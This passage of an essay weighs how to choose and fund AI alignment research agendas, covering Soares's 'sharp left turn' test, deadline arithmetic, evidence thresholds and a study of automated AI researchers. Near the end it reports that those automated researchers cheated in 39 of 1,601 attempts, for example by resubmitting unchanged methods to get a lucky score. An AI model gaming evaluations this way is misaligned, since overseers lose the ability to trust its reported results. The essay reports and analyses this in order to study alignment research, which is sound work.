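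Shimi recommends a habit of the investor Paul Graham, who tries to imagine how a weak-sounding business idea could grow into another Microsoft. This helps with understanding an idea but is less useful for choosing between ideas, because an imaginative person can think of a way that almost any idea could have great success. Shimi does apply some filter, since he thinks all the researchers he discusses understand the standard reasons why alignment is hard.

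Readers of *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* pointed out in the comments that it doesn't count the unpromising ideas that failed. One bet that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too", and asked whether the ideas that turned out well had any qualities people could have recognised at the time. Readers also noted that alignment differs from most of Shimi's historical cases, because alignment researchers have to solve a particular problem, while historians count an unpromising idea as a success if it solved any important one.

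Another reader pointed out that some problems have no solution, such as finding a general formula for fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. He thought a few people should try to prove that alignment is impossible, and Shimi said he was open to this. Such a proof would be a very valuable kind of rejection, because it would give people a strong reason not to build the systems in question.

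### Would success be enough?

Three months after Shimi, Soares applied a stricter test in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He asked whether an agenda would solve the hard part of the problem if it achieved everything its researchers hoped for. He thinks the hard part is a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

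Soares thinks training AI systems to be truthful fails this test, because nobody has explained why truthfulness would survive the turn. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes it. Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to form them. If he is right, people might be able to identify a system's concepts even after it has changed how it thinks. Soares doubts the hypothesis and expects the agenda to fail, but he is glad somebody is trying it.

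The test separates two estimates that people often confuse: the chance that an agenda will achieve its aims and the chance that achieving them would help. Suppose one agenda has a 50 per cent chance of achieving its aims, and a 2 per cent chance that this would solve the hard part of alignment. Its overall chance of solving the hard part is 1 per cent. Another agenda has only a 5 per cent chance of achieving its aims, but a 50 per cent chance that this would solve the hard part, so its overall chance is 2.5 per cent. A funder who considered only feasibility would choose the first agenda, even though the second is more likely to solve the hard part.

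Soares would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas" that passed his test. If each agenda had an independent 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). With five such agendas, it is about 10 per cent. He thought most of the field was working on something else, and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

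Soares's test is only as reliable as his account of the hard part. He argues mostly with imaginary versions of other researchers, and admits that he has probably misunderstood some of them. He does not expect much more evidence about the sharp left turn to appear before it happens, so a funder cannot wait to see whether he is right. Someone who gives his account a 30 per cent chance of being right has good reason to fund some agendas that pass his test and some that address other dangers. Soares also thinks it is good for some people to look for ways round the problem.

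### An uncertain deadline

A research agenda can be sound and still be too slow. Soares guessed that the kind of theoretical work he favours would take a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds if progress continued at the past decade's rate. Shimi thought the field might have only 5 to 15 years.

Suppose agenda L has a 0.3 chance of success if it gets ten years, and agenda S has a 0.1 chance if it gets two. Neither achieves anything if time runs out first. Each agenda's overall chance of success is its chance given enough time multiplied by the chance that it gets that time.

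| Chance of having ten years | Chance of having two years | Agenda L | Agenda S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.097 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

L leads whenever the chance of having ten years is more than a third of the chance of having two. In the last row L leads again because S may also run out of time, so a closer deadline does not always favour the quicker agenda.

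A field with enough people can pursue both agendas. If they succeed or fail independently once they have enough time, the chance that at least one succeeds, using the figures in the middle row, is 0.09 + 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.144. But L has to start now, because if funders waited two years to see whether S worked, L would need twelve years from now instead of ten.

Shaw thinks people can rank proposals for urgent research, but in alignment research they also disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast is for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

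In August 2026 AI Futures Project described a simple way to forecast this date from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If uplift is now only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. His estimates draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who he thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

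Another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. If the coder's arrival were the deadline, the chance of having ten years would be a little under 0.2, as in the last two rows of the table. That is an early deadline, because the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. Alignment research could also continue, perhaps faster, after AI systems took over the coding. For anyone who expects several more years for these reasons, the rows closer to the first are a better fit.

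### When a mistake is expensive

When time runs out, people may be tempted to rely on whichever agenda is furthest advanced. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough without considering how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as classifying an ambiguous tissue sample. Alignment researchers make similar choices when they decide whether an ambiguous answer from a model counts as deception.

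The point can be put as a sum. Suppose that relying on a claim gains G if it is true and loses C if it is false. If p is the probability that it is true, relying on it is worthwhile only if pG > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(G + C).

p has to be above 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, and above 99 per cent if the loss is 99 times the gain.

High stakes therefore lower the standard for pursuing an alignment agenda and raise the standard for accepting its results. The more valuable it would be to solve alignment, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify working on an agenda. But if a method's failure would do more harm, people need stronger evidence before they rely on it to train or release a system. The argument that the stakes are too high to wait for proof may justify a research grant without justifying a product launch.

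Engineers already use safety cases to set out the evidence before they rely on a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for letting a model answer customers' questions may therefore not justify letting it run experiments unsupervised.

A company also relies on its safeguards when it trains a more powerful model internally. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI first wanted to train smaller models, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It was applying a standard for acceptance, since it could have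 kept funding all its alignment projects while the run waited. As with milestones, such a standard restrains a company only if someone decides beforehand how much evidence is enough.

### Costs that fall on other people

When Curtis-Trudel and colleagues subtract costs from expected gains, they leave out moral considerations and some costs to the rest of society. This simplification is sensible for research on protein shapes, but in alignment research the omitted costs may be the largest.

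Some alignment research also speeds up AI development. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI assistant that OpenAI might train to help its alignment team. The rest of the company could use the same assistant to build more powerful systems. The post doubts that the assistant would help safety research more than development, but says it could still do more good than harm. Soares complains that some newcomers to the field end up doing "capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment research".

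We can use the deadline example to estimate this harm roughly. Suppose a project directly adds two percentage points to the chance that alignment succeeds, but also brings powerful AI closer, reducing the chance of having ten years from 0.6 to 0.5. Agenda L's chance of success then drops from 18 to 15 per cent. This three-point loss is larger than the two-point gain, so the project does more harm than good. Estimates of how much one project moves the deadline will usually be very uncertain, but a funder who leaves this effect out is in effect assuming that it is zero.

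False reassurance is another such drawback. Rob Bensinger, whom Soares quotes, worried that describing ordinary image classifiers as "aligned" would give the field a false sense of progress on the harder problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this worry more precise for research done by AI systems. It distinguishes failing to find a solution, which people would at least know about, from producing one that looks compelling but contains unnoticed errors. The second outcome is worse because people would act on the flawed solution. The paper considers this a serious risk even if none of the AI systems is trying to sabotage the work, since many important tasks in alignment research are vague and hard for anyone to check.

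A small chance of false reassurance can outweigh everything else. Programme B, the long shot in the earlier example, had a total of 8.5 units and a 40 per cent chance of reaching no verdict. Suppose that in 2 of those 40 percentage points people instead wrongly accept B's method, which would lose 1,000 units. B's total then falls by 20 units to −11.5. If stricter checks cut the chance of wrongly accepting the method to 0.2 per cent, the total falls by only 2 units to 6.5, and B is worth pursuing again, although its chance of success has not changed. Funders can back more doubtful agendas if the people who build AI systems are strict about what they rely on.

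### When AI systems do the research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* how cheap some of this research has become. Working with Anthropic, they built automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

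Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a way of training the target model, and wrote up the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The researchers could read and build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

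Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five public benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, rather than the 0.6 an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

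For all ten faults, the top method also improved on the original model on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison. This last test is the most convincing because Chen and colleagues had not used it to choose which methods to report.

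They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. These researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. The comparison is stronger evidence about cost. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's work would cost $1,200.

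In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten faults.

For faults like these, alignment researchers can now try a method in an hour and drop it if it fails, much as neural network researchers could with MNIST, so even unlikely ideas are worth testing. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already knew how to measure, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. For example, nobody can score Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions by training a small model for half an hour.

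Making more attempts also does not guarantee a wider range of approaches. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the automated methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of techniques. A hundred and fifty such attempts differ from Soares's hundred uncorrelated agendas because one mistaken assumption could defeat nearly all the attempts. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the winner did much better in the simulated conversations on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Starting from a human idea did not change the automated researchers' scores, though all of them had already read published human research.

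Testing many methods also produces lucky results. If 150 useless methods each had a 1 per cent chance of looking good on a benchmark, at least one would do so about 78 per cent of the time. Requiring success on a second, independent benchmark with the same error rate would cut this to about 1.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was a method they reported, but Chen and colleagues warn that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

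Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call the wider danger "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which AI tools lead scientists to think ideas more worth pursuing than they are. A tool may make an idea look more plausible than it is, as when AlphaFold predicts with high confidence a stable shape for part of a protein that has none. It may also suggest ideas that look fruitful but lead nowhere. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others in which experts carried out research ideas on language processing, and a language model's ideas proved less fruitful than those of human experts. A tool may also make some research so quick and cheap that scientists choose it and neglect slower work that they will need later.

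Benchmarks can produce all of these illusions in alignment research. In the earlier example, a cheaper method made eight modest programmes a better choice than Programme B. Each had an expected value of 8 and a cost of 0.5. If improvements on their benchmarks were worth only a tenth of what people supposed, each programme would be worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and all eight together 2.4, against 8.5 for B. A funder should therefore spend part of what automation saves on finding out how much the improvements are worth. Chen and colleagues, for example, have not tested whether their improvements would last if a company then trained the model extensively for other tasks.
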